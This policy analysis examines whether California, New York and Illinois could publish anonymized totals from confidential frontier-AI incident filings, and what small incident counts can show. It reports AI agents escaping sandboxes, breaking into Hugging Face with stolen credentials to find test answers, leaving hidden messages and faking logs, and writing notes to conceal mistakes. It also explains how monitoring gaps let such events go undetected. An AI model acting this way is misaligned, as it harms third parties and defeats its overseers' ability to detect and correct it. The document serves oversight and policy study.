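# Publishing Anonymized Totals from Confidential AI Safety Filings

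## Confidential filings by AI developers and the bodies that assess AI risk

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required them to send a state agency confidential reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

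Neither the public nor the two international expert groups that governments have asked to assess the risks of AI can read these filings. Regulators could keep the documents confidential and publish only anonymized totals and trends, such as how many incidents occurred in a year, of what types, and whether the number is rising. Whether such figures would protect the companies, and whether anyone would learn much from them, depends heavily on how many companies file.

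### Who counts as a frontier developer

California defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a costly general-purpose model on which people can build many applications) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, and a large frontier developer is one whose revenue, with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York uses matching terms. Its law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on somebody else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the thousands of businesses that run on these models file nothing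 under it.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That estimate conflicts with the same page's claim that no current model comes anywhere near the law's threshold, which would mean the law covers almost nobody. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, provides evidence against that claim. It estimates that training Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, took more than 10^26 operations, so xAI probably belongs on the list as well.

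The range of five to eight still looks about right. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and research labs. Outsiders can't easily determine the exact number. Few companies have publicly said that they passed the threshold, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. A company also qualifies as soon as it starts a large enough training run, which it may not announce.

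JD Supra expects the law to cover far more companies over time, and there is a good argument for that. The threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations, while Epoch AI's median projection is that the largest training runs will grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. At that rate, the largest run would be nearly a hundred times larger after three years, and companies well behind the leaders could reach the threshold. The same projection puts around 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

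Those are counts of models, though, and a few companies can train many models. Thirty models could come from six companies training five each. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep up the heaviest spending, yet the number of models above the threshold still reaches 61 by 2030. The threshold may also change, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. Raising the threshold would deliberately keep the group of filers small. A regulator would be wise to plan for fewer than ten filers over the next year or two.

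Any total from California's files would cover only a small group of developers and leave out those whose models fall below the threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) judged that the latest models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, would fall below it, even though a US government center had found in tests that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safety rules) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

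### What the companies file in confidence

Both documents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters.

The first kind follows a critical safety incident, which the law defines narrowly. The National Law Review summary lists unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or loss of control over the model, when either results in death or bodily injury. It also lists harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls. "Catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The statutory text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way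 such a catastrophe could happen.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can submit incident reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

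The second kind of filing is the internal-use risk assessment. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models inside the company. The statute, as quoted by Cal OES, requires this "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. A company can use a model on its own code and research before any customer sees it, but it publishes a transparency report on the model's capabilities and safety tests only when it is about to deploy the model. Until then, the state may learn of a risk inside the company only from the confidential summary. Smaller frontier developers do not owe this summary, so a pooled figure on internal risk would cover no more companies than an incident count, and possibly fewer.

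California exempts incident reports from its public records laws to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. Cal OES will publish anonymized and aggregated summaries of incidents each year, starting on January 1, 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's law, which takes effect on the same date, gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). More than one regulator will therefore soon hold files on much the same few companies.

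### The international assessors and the evidence they lack

California designed its law to produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. It recommended policies that generate evidence for later decisions and supported adverse event reporting, which collects accounts of harm after a product is in use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law that followed as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench the wrong policies because AI changes so fast, but waiting may leave society exposed. The law tries to ease this dilemma by getting information from companies that hold much of the relevant expertise.

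However, it collects that information in one state's files, and governments elsewhere face the same dilemma. They rely on international assessments, in which experts from multiple countries review the scientific evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Two of these assessments stand out.

The older of the two is the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, in the United Kingdom. Its latest edition, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The experts had full discretion over the content. According to CADE's summary of the edition, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding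 capabilities*, developers often retain proprietary control over key information, and evaluations before a model's release do not always predict how it behaves in the real world. Together, these findings make records of actual incidents more valuable, and companies and regulators hold those records.

The UN General Assembly created the newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 by resolution 79/325. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Its 40 members come from all UN regions and serve in a personal capacity, according to CADE (2026). The panel launched the report in New York on July 1, 2026, days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.

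According to The Next Web (2026), that report also describes an evidence dilemma, and its main concern is concentration. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, and companies based there build most frontier models. This implies that evidence is concentrated too, because records of how a model behaved in testing or on the company's own network originate with the company that ran it. Experts from the other countries the panel serves have to wait for that company to publish, or for a regulator to pass something on.

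### The proposal and two doubts about it

The obvious approach is for the regulator to keep each filing confidential and publish only combined totals and trends, without company names. This would protect the companies' trade secrets. International assessments could then cite an official figure for how often serious incidents occur, instead of relying on press reports and whatever companies choose to disclose, as they do now.

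The first doubt about publishing totals is that a total covering six firms, unlike one covering thousands, may not keep each firm's filings secret. If a yearly summary records a single theft of model weights, and newspapers have already reported a theft at one company, a reader can match the entry to that company and learn whatever else the entry contains, even though the summary names nobody. Rival developers can infer more, since each knows its own filings and can subtract them from the total.

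The second doubt is whether a figure that is safe to publish would be useful. A single annual total covering every type of incident at every company might rise from one to three by chance, or because one developer read the law more strictly. Publishing a zero could be worse than publishing nothing, because it would encourage people to think the risk is lower than it is. Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

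When a regulator adds the type of incident, the month, or whether the model was already on sale to a published figure, the figure becomes more useful to scientists. Each added detail also reduces the number of companies the figure could describe, which makes it easier to identify the company involved.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 makes these doubts more concrete. OpenAI was testing its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular repository of open-source AI tools.

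KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the incident using the two companies' statements. OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetches software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network, and reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other means.

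The campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. When KQED published its article, it was still unclear whether the models had taken any customer or partner data.

Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, then announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing and said so publicly. It also told law enforcement and other government authorities, a spokesperson said. California's law did not require a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the event.

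One day before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system, as a researcher had challenged it to do, and then reached the wider internet. At the time of KQED's report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed none, which could mean that they had no failures or that they kept them quiet. A reliable total across all developers would help distinguish these possibilities, even with every name removed.

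## What the laws mean by an anonymized and aggregated report

Starting January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires Cal OES to "produce a report with anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" each year and send it to the Legislature and the Governor. Each report covers the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the last one. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that federal or state law prohibits it from disclosing. The bill contains little more on the subject, so the report's value will depend mostly on how Cal OES interprets this wording.

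### Whether the public will see the first report

In August 2026, California's online list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature showed a due date of January 1, 2027 for this report and no filing date.

It is less clear whether the public will be able to read the report once Cal OES files it. The Legislature's analysis of the bill described published summaries, but the enacted text only requires Cal OES to "produce" the report and "transmit" it. Lawmakers could have required publication explicitly, as they did elsewhere in the same act, where large developers must "clearly and conspicuously publish" their safety frameworks on their websites.

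Still, the report will probably become public. The state's list has columns for each report's title and web address, and the California State Assembly (2026) records the agency reports it receives, including one on generative AI trials logged in May 2026. The exemption from the state's public records law covers the original filings but not the annual report, so a member of the public could request a copy. The best evidence is the anonymity requirement. Another part of the law lets Cal OES send the original incident reports to the Legislature and the Governor, so hiding names from them in the annual report would make little sense unless lawmakers expected other people to read it.

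Even a public report might not be very informative, because Cal OES could arguably meet its duty with two paragraphs of prose. Its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which links to the reporting portal, explains how to submit filings confidentially but includes no plan for presenting totals.

### What "anonymized" and "aggregated" could mean

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" and "property", but not "anonymized" or "aggregated".

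"Anonymized" could mean that Cal OES deletes the names, or that it makes sure nobody can work out which company an entry concerns. The second is much harder to do when fewer than ten companies file. The law also leaves open whose identity Cal OES must protect. CalMatters, a California news organization, took the word to mean that the public won't learn which AI models were involved. That is the natural reading, but an incident report could also identify a victim, an employee or the member of the public who sent it.

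The Legislature was more specific about protecting employees than about protecting companies. From the same date, the Attorney General must produce a separate annual report, also anonymized and aggregated, on whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Attorney General must leave out information that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. The list of exclusions for Cal OES doesn't include a company's identity or damage to its reputation, so a company that wants to stay unnamed has to rely on the word "anonymized", or argue that naming it would reveal a trade secret or weaken its security.

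These two California reports will concern the same few companies, but comparing their totals would be a mistake. Employees can report a danger or a violation of the law that never led to an incident. The whistleblower provisions also define a critical safety incident more broadly, so a theft of model weights counts even if it only damages property.

"Aggregated" is just as vague. Cal OES could take it to mean collecting information about several incidents in one document, so a paragraph on each incident with the names removed would be enough. Or it could take the word to require figures computed over several incidents or companies. The wording better supports the second reading, because nameless paragraphs would already be "anonymized", and "aggregated" would add nothing under the first reading. However, legislators often write such pairs without much thought, and a court might not put much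 weight on the difference.

Neither reading settles what Cal OES should do in a year with a single incident. The law sets no minimum number of incidents or companies, and a total of one describes one event. Cal OES must report every year, but it could decide that the exclusions cover some of the details.

### How an aggregate differs from other disclosures

The stricter sense of "aggregated" is the useful one here because it separates an aggregate from three other kinds of disclosure that people could easily mistake for one. For example, "four incidents, three of them during internal use" is an aggregate if the incidents come from several companies' filings.

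A redacted report is a single company's document with parts blacked out, and readers usually know whose it is. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety frameworks and transparency reports they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large frontier developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

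An unnamed case summary describes one event in some detail without naming those involved. KQED's account of the Hugging Face attack would become one if an editor deleted the company names. Such a summary can explain how a model escaped its sandbox, which a count cannot do, but the details would identify the company.

A developer's own disclosure identifies the company, which chooses what to include. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has compiled examples. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, and Anthropic publishes the number of accounts banned, appeals processed and law enforcement requests received. These totals each cover one company's users, so they don't show how companies across the industry compare. The institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta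 or xAI. Its list runs to October 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

A developer that redacts a published document has to describe the redaction, but the law doesn't require Cal OES to disclose that it left something out of the annual report. Readers may therefore be unable to tell a year without incidents from a year in which the agency withheld them. Cal OES should fix this by including a sentence in the report that notes when it has omitted material.

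### Which incidents Cal OES will count

The annual report covers incidents that Cal OES reviewed during the period, which may differ from the incidents that happened in it. The law sets no deadline for the agency's review. Suppose a company discovers an incident on December 20, 2026 and reports it on January 3. The incident can't appear in a report that Cal OES files on January 1, so it would probably first appear a year later. A review backlog could move several incidents from one year's total into the next.

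Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The total therefore depends partly on how many public reports the agency reviews. Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The agency also has to merge reports of the same event, since the law asks for information about incidents. If a company files a report and later amends it, and a member of the public reports the same event, the total should rise by one.

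The law also encourages developers to volunteer reports about models below the 10^26 threshold. It isn't clear whether these reports belong in the total, because the legal definition of a critical safety incident refers only to frontier models.

Under this wording, Cal OES might not receive reports of the most urgent incidents. The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. The usual 15-day duty to report to Cal OES is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The company probably owes both notices, but a lawyer could argue that the urgent one replaces the other. Illinois left out "subject to", which makes that argument harder there.

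For the incidents that do arrive, the reporting form limits what Cal OES can tabulate. By law it must include:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Cal OES can use the dates to count incidents by month or quarter, and the reasons to sort them into the four categories of the legal definition, such as loss of control that causes death or injury. Splitting each category by whether the incident involved internal use gives eight cells a year. Most of those cells will probably contain a zero or a one, because there are so few companies and the definition is one that CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a high bar.

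Any other detail has to come from the short description, which each company writes in its own words. Staff could sort the descriptions by cause, but the results would depend on what companies happened to mention. If one company writes that its monitoring caught the problem and another doesn't mention monitoring, Cal OES can't tell whether the second company's monitoring failed. The required fields also leave out how many people the incident harmed, what the company did about it and how widely people were using the model, so the agency can't calculate a rate from the form alone. The four fields are a minimum, so Cal OES can add questions, but it is less clear that companies would have to answer them.

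The annual report covers critical safety incidents, not internal-use risk assessments. The closest it comes to internal risk is the form's question about internal use, which only captures risks that have already led to a serious incident, while the assessments are supposed to identify risks before anything happens. Cal OES might add a pooled summary of the assessments on its own initiative, since the law doesn't expressly forbid it. But lawmakers also told the agency to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", so a cautious official would probably want explicit authority first.

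Finally, some companies may stop reporting incidents to California. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. As long as the developer meets that standard, California treats it as compliant with the state's incident-reporting section, even if the standard doesn't require any report to California.

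If half of the developers took this route, the state's total could fall by half with no change in safety. An international assessor who compared the two years might report an improvement. Cal OES could prevent this mistake by publishing how many companies reported directly to it each year, but the provision doesn't require it to. The problem is hypothetical for now, and the same CalMatters article described federal regulation as unlikely. But a federal agency could open this route with a guidance document, without waiting for Congress.

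The list of reportable incidents may also change. In November 2026 a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the Legislature adopts the recommendation, Cal OES will need to count the old and new categories separately, or its totals will jump just because the law changed.

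### Who can read the original filings

The exemption from public records law covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports. The Legislature justified this limit on public access, as the state constitution requires, by saying that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That reason is narrower than the protection of trade secrets, and part of it weakens with time. Once a company has repaired a flaw, a summary that mentions it months later can hardly disrupt the response, which is a reason to give more detail about older incidents. But a description of an attack could still help somebody repeat it elsewhere, and the separate ban on compromising trade secrets applies however old the incident is.

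The Attorney General or Cal OES may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The sharing provision doesn't mention internal-use assessments.

It doesn't name a foreign government or an international body either, so the experts behind the International AI Safety Report and the members of the UN panel have no right to see an incident report and no procedure for requesting one. A federal agency that received a report could choose to pass it on. For international assessors, the annual report is the only regular source of information that the law creates from these incident filings.

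### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, including the phrase "anonymized and aggregated" and the four fields on the form, but neither defines the phrase. This report takes the text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act from a bill on the New York State Senate website that replaced the original version. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk reference material, lists the same reporting provisions under section 1422 of the state's General Business Law.

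| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annual report due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Who produces it | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| What it must contain | Incident information | Incident information, other relevant safety information and developments, any proposed changes to the law | Same as New York |
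| Usual deadline for a company's incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who may receive individual incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Must companies that follow a federal standard send the state copies? | No | Yes | No |

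The most important difference from California's law is that the annual reports in New York and Illinois cover more than incidents. New York's office must include any information that it "deems relevant to frontier model safety", and Illinois has nearly the same rule. The words "anonymized and aggregated" apply only to the incident information, so a plain reading would let both states add unnamed case summaries or a pooled account of internal-use assessments. The same exclusions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security still apply. These reports could be much more useful to scientists than California's, although they will arrive one and two years later.

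New York also handles the federal exemption better. A company that follows a federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report it sends to federal authorities, so the state's total stays complete. Illinois has no such rule, and its exemption covers the whole act, not just incident reporting. But Illinois accepts a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits, which should rule out most federal standards.

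New York gives officials more freedom to share filings. They may send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to other "governmental entities", a term the law doesn't define. A foreign government's AI safety agency might qualify if the term is read broadly, but a panel of scientists serving in a personal capacity would be less likely to. The law may also contain a drafting mistake. Its exemption from public records requests refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them to the state is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption to the summaries anyway, though a company might not want to rely on that.

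Illinois must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statements it requires from 2027. Assessors could use the number of developers listed as a denominator for any Illinois total, although the list won't include smaller frontier developers, which also have to report incidents. When the state publishes an incident without naming the developer, anyone could also use the list to identify likely candidates. Illinois lawmakers used the same verbs as California's for the annual report, "produce" and "transmit", so its publication is no more certain than in California.

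### The European Union

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code's ninth safety commitment covers serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must report an incident's timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause. They must make the first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

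These reports would contain much of what California's form leaves out. Regulators could count incidents by cause or measure how long companies take to resolve them. The institute's summary of the commitment includes no duty to publish totals, but this is weak evidence about the EU as a whole. The code consists of promises by companies, so a duty on European regulators would have to come from the AI Act or from the regulators' own decisions. Unless one of these creates such a duty, international assessors shouldn't count on a European total.

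## What a count of incident reports measures

The first annual total that Cal OES publishes will count the incidents that passed through several filters, most of which can change while frontier AI models behave exactly as before. Many readers will mistake the total for the number of dangerous things those models did that year.

### From an event to a published number

Call an "event" any occasion when a frontier model does something that bears on safety, such as escaping its sandbox, whether or not anyone notices. An event adds one to the state's total only if each of these steps follows:

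1. Somebody, usually the developer, detects it.
2. It meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident.
3. The developer files a report.
4. Cal OES reviews the report.

The expected total is therefore a product:

total = events × share detected × share of those that meet the definition × share of those filed × share of those reviewed

Suppose that 40 events happen in a year, companies file every report they owe, and Cal OES reviews all of them promptly. If companies detect half of the events and the law covers a tenth of those detected, the total is 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2. The next year there are again 40 events, but companies have improved their monitoring and detect 80% of them, and the Legislature has widened the definition to cover half of those detected. The total is now 40 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16. Better monitoring multiplied the total by 1.6 and the wider definition multiplied it by 5,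 so it rose eightfold with no change in the number of events.

The total can also fail to show a real increase. If the number of events doubled to 80 while detection fell from 50% to 25%, the total under the old definition would stay at 2.

Cal OES knows how many reports it has reviewed, and it can sometimes check whether a company failed to file. It has no direct way of knowing how many events the companies missed.

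### Events that companies miss or find late

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study by two Georgetown University researchers, provides the best public evidence on detection. It codes 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules. All became public between February and September 2026 through a primary source, such as a developer's own report. In several cases, companies caught a problem late or only in part.

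While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote themselves notes for later stages of long tasks, including instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor that covered 20% of samples caught this six weeks later. The chance of detecting a problem also depends on how often it occurs, so 20% coverage doesn't mean that OpenAI detects 20% of events. A monitor that reads one sample in five, and recognizes the problem whenever it sees it, has a 20% chance of catching something that happens once and an 89% chance of catching something that happens in ten samples. Since the models often followed these instructions, the six-week delay suggests that the monitor also missed the problem in some of the samples it read, or that nobody acted on its first warnings.

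In July, after scanning its records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached real companies' systems during hacking tests. A later review found a fourth that the scan had missed, and the scan may well have missed others too.

In the Hugging Face case, people noticed early signs but didn't respond adequately. An OpenAI team saw problematic behavior in late May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI ran the test without the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and has since said that its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face's security software also detected the attack at first but failed to alert the staff on call.

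Outsiders found some events instead. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, searched public web-scanning records and found that agents had probed three public data providers for weaknesses in May and June. They linked two of the three cases to OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that Reuters later connected OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI may have already known about that incident, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed to detect the incident or failed to disclose it.

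Somebody eventually found all of these cases, so they are little help in estimating how many remain hidden. Lemieux and Abouzeid say their sample can't show how common such behavior is, because it could include a case only if somebody observed and disclosed it. OpenAI attached a similar warning to its own reports.

Detection may also get harder as models improve. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent used fake identities to push malicious code into a real software project and then, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This is a serious problem for the part of California's definition that covers models deceiving their developers. The more skillfully a model deceives its developer, the less likely the developer is to notice and report it, so a falling number of deception reports could mean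 either that models deceive less often or that their deception is harder to detect.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the second step, the legal definition, can remove from the count. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

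Most of the California Legislature's definition clearly doesn't apply. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if somebody is killed or injured, and nobody was. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can count as a catastrophe only if the harm exceeds the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage, and the known harm at Hugging Face is far below them.

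The category for models that deceive their developers comes much closer. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but had designed it to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this deceived the developer and falls outside the exception. The answer would then depend on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law also requires but doesn't explain further.

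Snow testified before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A Cal OES spokesperson gave Mission Local only a general reason, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible, because scientists would learn very little from a total that mixed stolen passwords with escaped models. But it doesn't explain why this attack, which a developer's own models carried out against another company, belongs with the routine cases. Snow's testimony also isn't a formal rule, so Cal OES could take a different view of the next such attack, and its total would then rise because officials changed their minds.

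Critics have mostly blamed the law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the earlier bill could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such losses of control. Ziosi and colleagues also say California still has work to do, including making sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

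At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". This affects the third step, because a regulator that receives no reports can't easily tell whether the companies had nothing to report or ignored the law.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, and these did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Yet by November, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, and the governor had referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

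The first annual report, due about six weeks after the governor's statement, could show one or two incidents, or none. Nobody outside Cal OES can be sure, because the filings are confidential and a less famous case may qualify. For example, a company might have reported the concealment notes from GPT-5.6 Sol's training under the deception category. But if the total is zero, readers abroad could easily take 2026 for a quiet year. Cal OES could prevent this, without identifying any company, by adding a sentence explaining that the definition leaves out most sandbox escapes.

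### How the November proposals would change the series

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like the one on Hugging Face, according to CalMatters. The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on November 16. The report's recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu.

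According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the report recommends more incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". A wider definition therefore looks fairly likely, though its wording is undecided.

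The count depends heavily on how the law defines a reportable incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, but only for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not a model that escapes its sandbox and posts something harmless on a public website, or one that deceives only its own developer. If the Legislature chose a broader phrase, such as any loss of control, all three might count.

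Either version would make new totals impossible to compare with earlier ones unless Cal OES counts the old and new categories separately. It can't recount 2026 under the new definition, because companies never had to report events outside the old one. But it can mark each new report according to whether the original definition would have covered it, and publish something like "sixteen incidents, two of which would have counted before".

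A 48-hour deadline would also affect the count, because companies would file before they understood what had happened, and some reports would turn out to concern a software fault or a human intruder. Cal OES would have to decide whether to count reports as they arrive or after companies have corrected them. Counting corrected reports makes more sense for an annual total.

A narrow definition may be worth keeping, at least as a separate category. People tend to notice deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses even when the developer's monitoring fails, so a count of them would miss few. A count of sandbox escapes depends far more on how hard each company looks for them, so a company that invests in monitoring will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't. But the narrow count will be zero in almost every year, including the years just before a disaster. A wide count gives assessors something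 to study much sooner, provided they also know how the companies' monitoring has changed.

### What a few incidents can show

Small totals go up and down by chance, even when every incident is detected and the definition of an incident stays the same. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total when the average rate is steady.

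Suppose the total rises from 3 one year to 7 the next. If the underlying rate was the same in both years, each of the ten incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like ten tosses of a fair coin. The probability that seven or more land in the second year by luck is 176/1,024, or about one in six, so most scientists wouldn't treat the rise as evidence of a trend.

The table gives the second-year total that would be needed to bring this probability below the conventional 5%.

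| First-year total | Second-year total needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 |

Real changes can easily fail to meet these requirements. If the true average doubled from 3 incidents a year to 6, there would still be about a 20% chance that the second year's total was no higher than the first's. An assessor who waited for a clear rise in the totals could therefore miss a doubling of the risk.

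If the average rate were 3 reports a year, a year with none would still occur about 5% of the time, since e^−3 is about 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a total of zero rules out only average rates above about 3 reports a year. The number of actual events could be much higher. In the first year of the example, one event in twenty reached the total. At that ratio, 3 reports a year would correspond to 60 events, so a regulator could receive no reports in a year with dozens of escapes.

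This assumes that incidents are independent, which is optimistic. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the four Anthropic incidents as related because they all took place in tests built by the same outside partner, where a single configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. When incidents cluster, totals vary more than the Poisson distribution implies, and even a rise from 3 to 10 could come from one faulty test setup.

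The choice of unit can also change the total. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Lemieux and Abouzeid count it as one incident. A regulator could reasonably count it as one, as two if it separated the main break-in from the agents that copied private test data into a public dataset, or as many more if it counted every server. California's law doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins. With totals this small, a change in the unit could easily outweigh any real trend, so using the same unit consistently matters more than which unit is chosen.

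### Rates and the missing denominators

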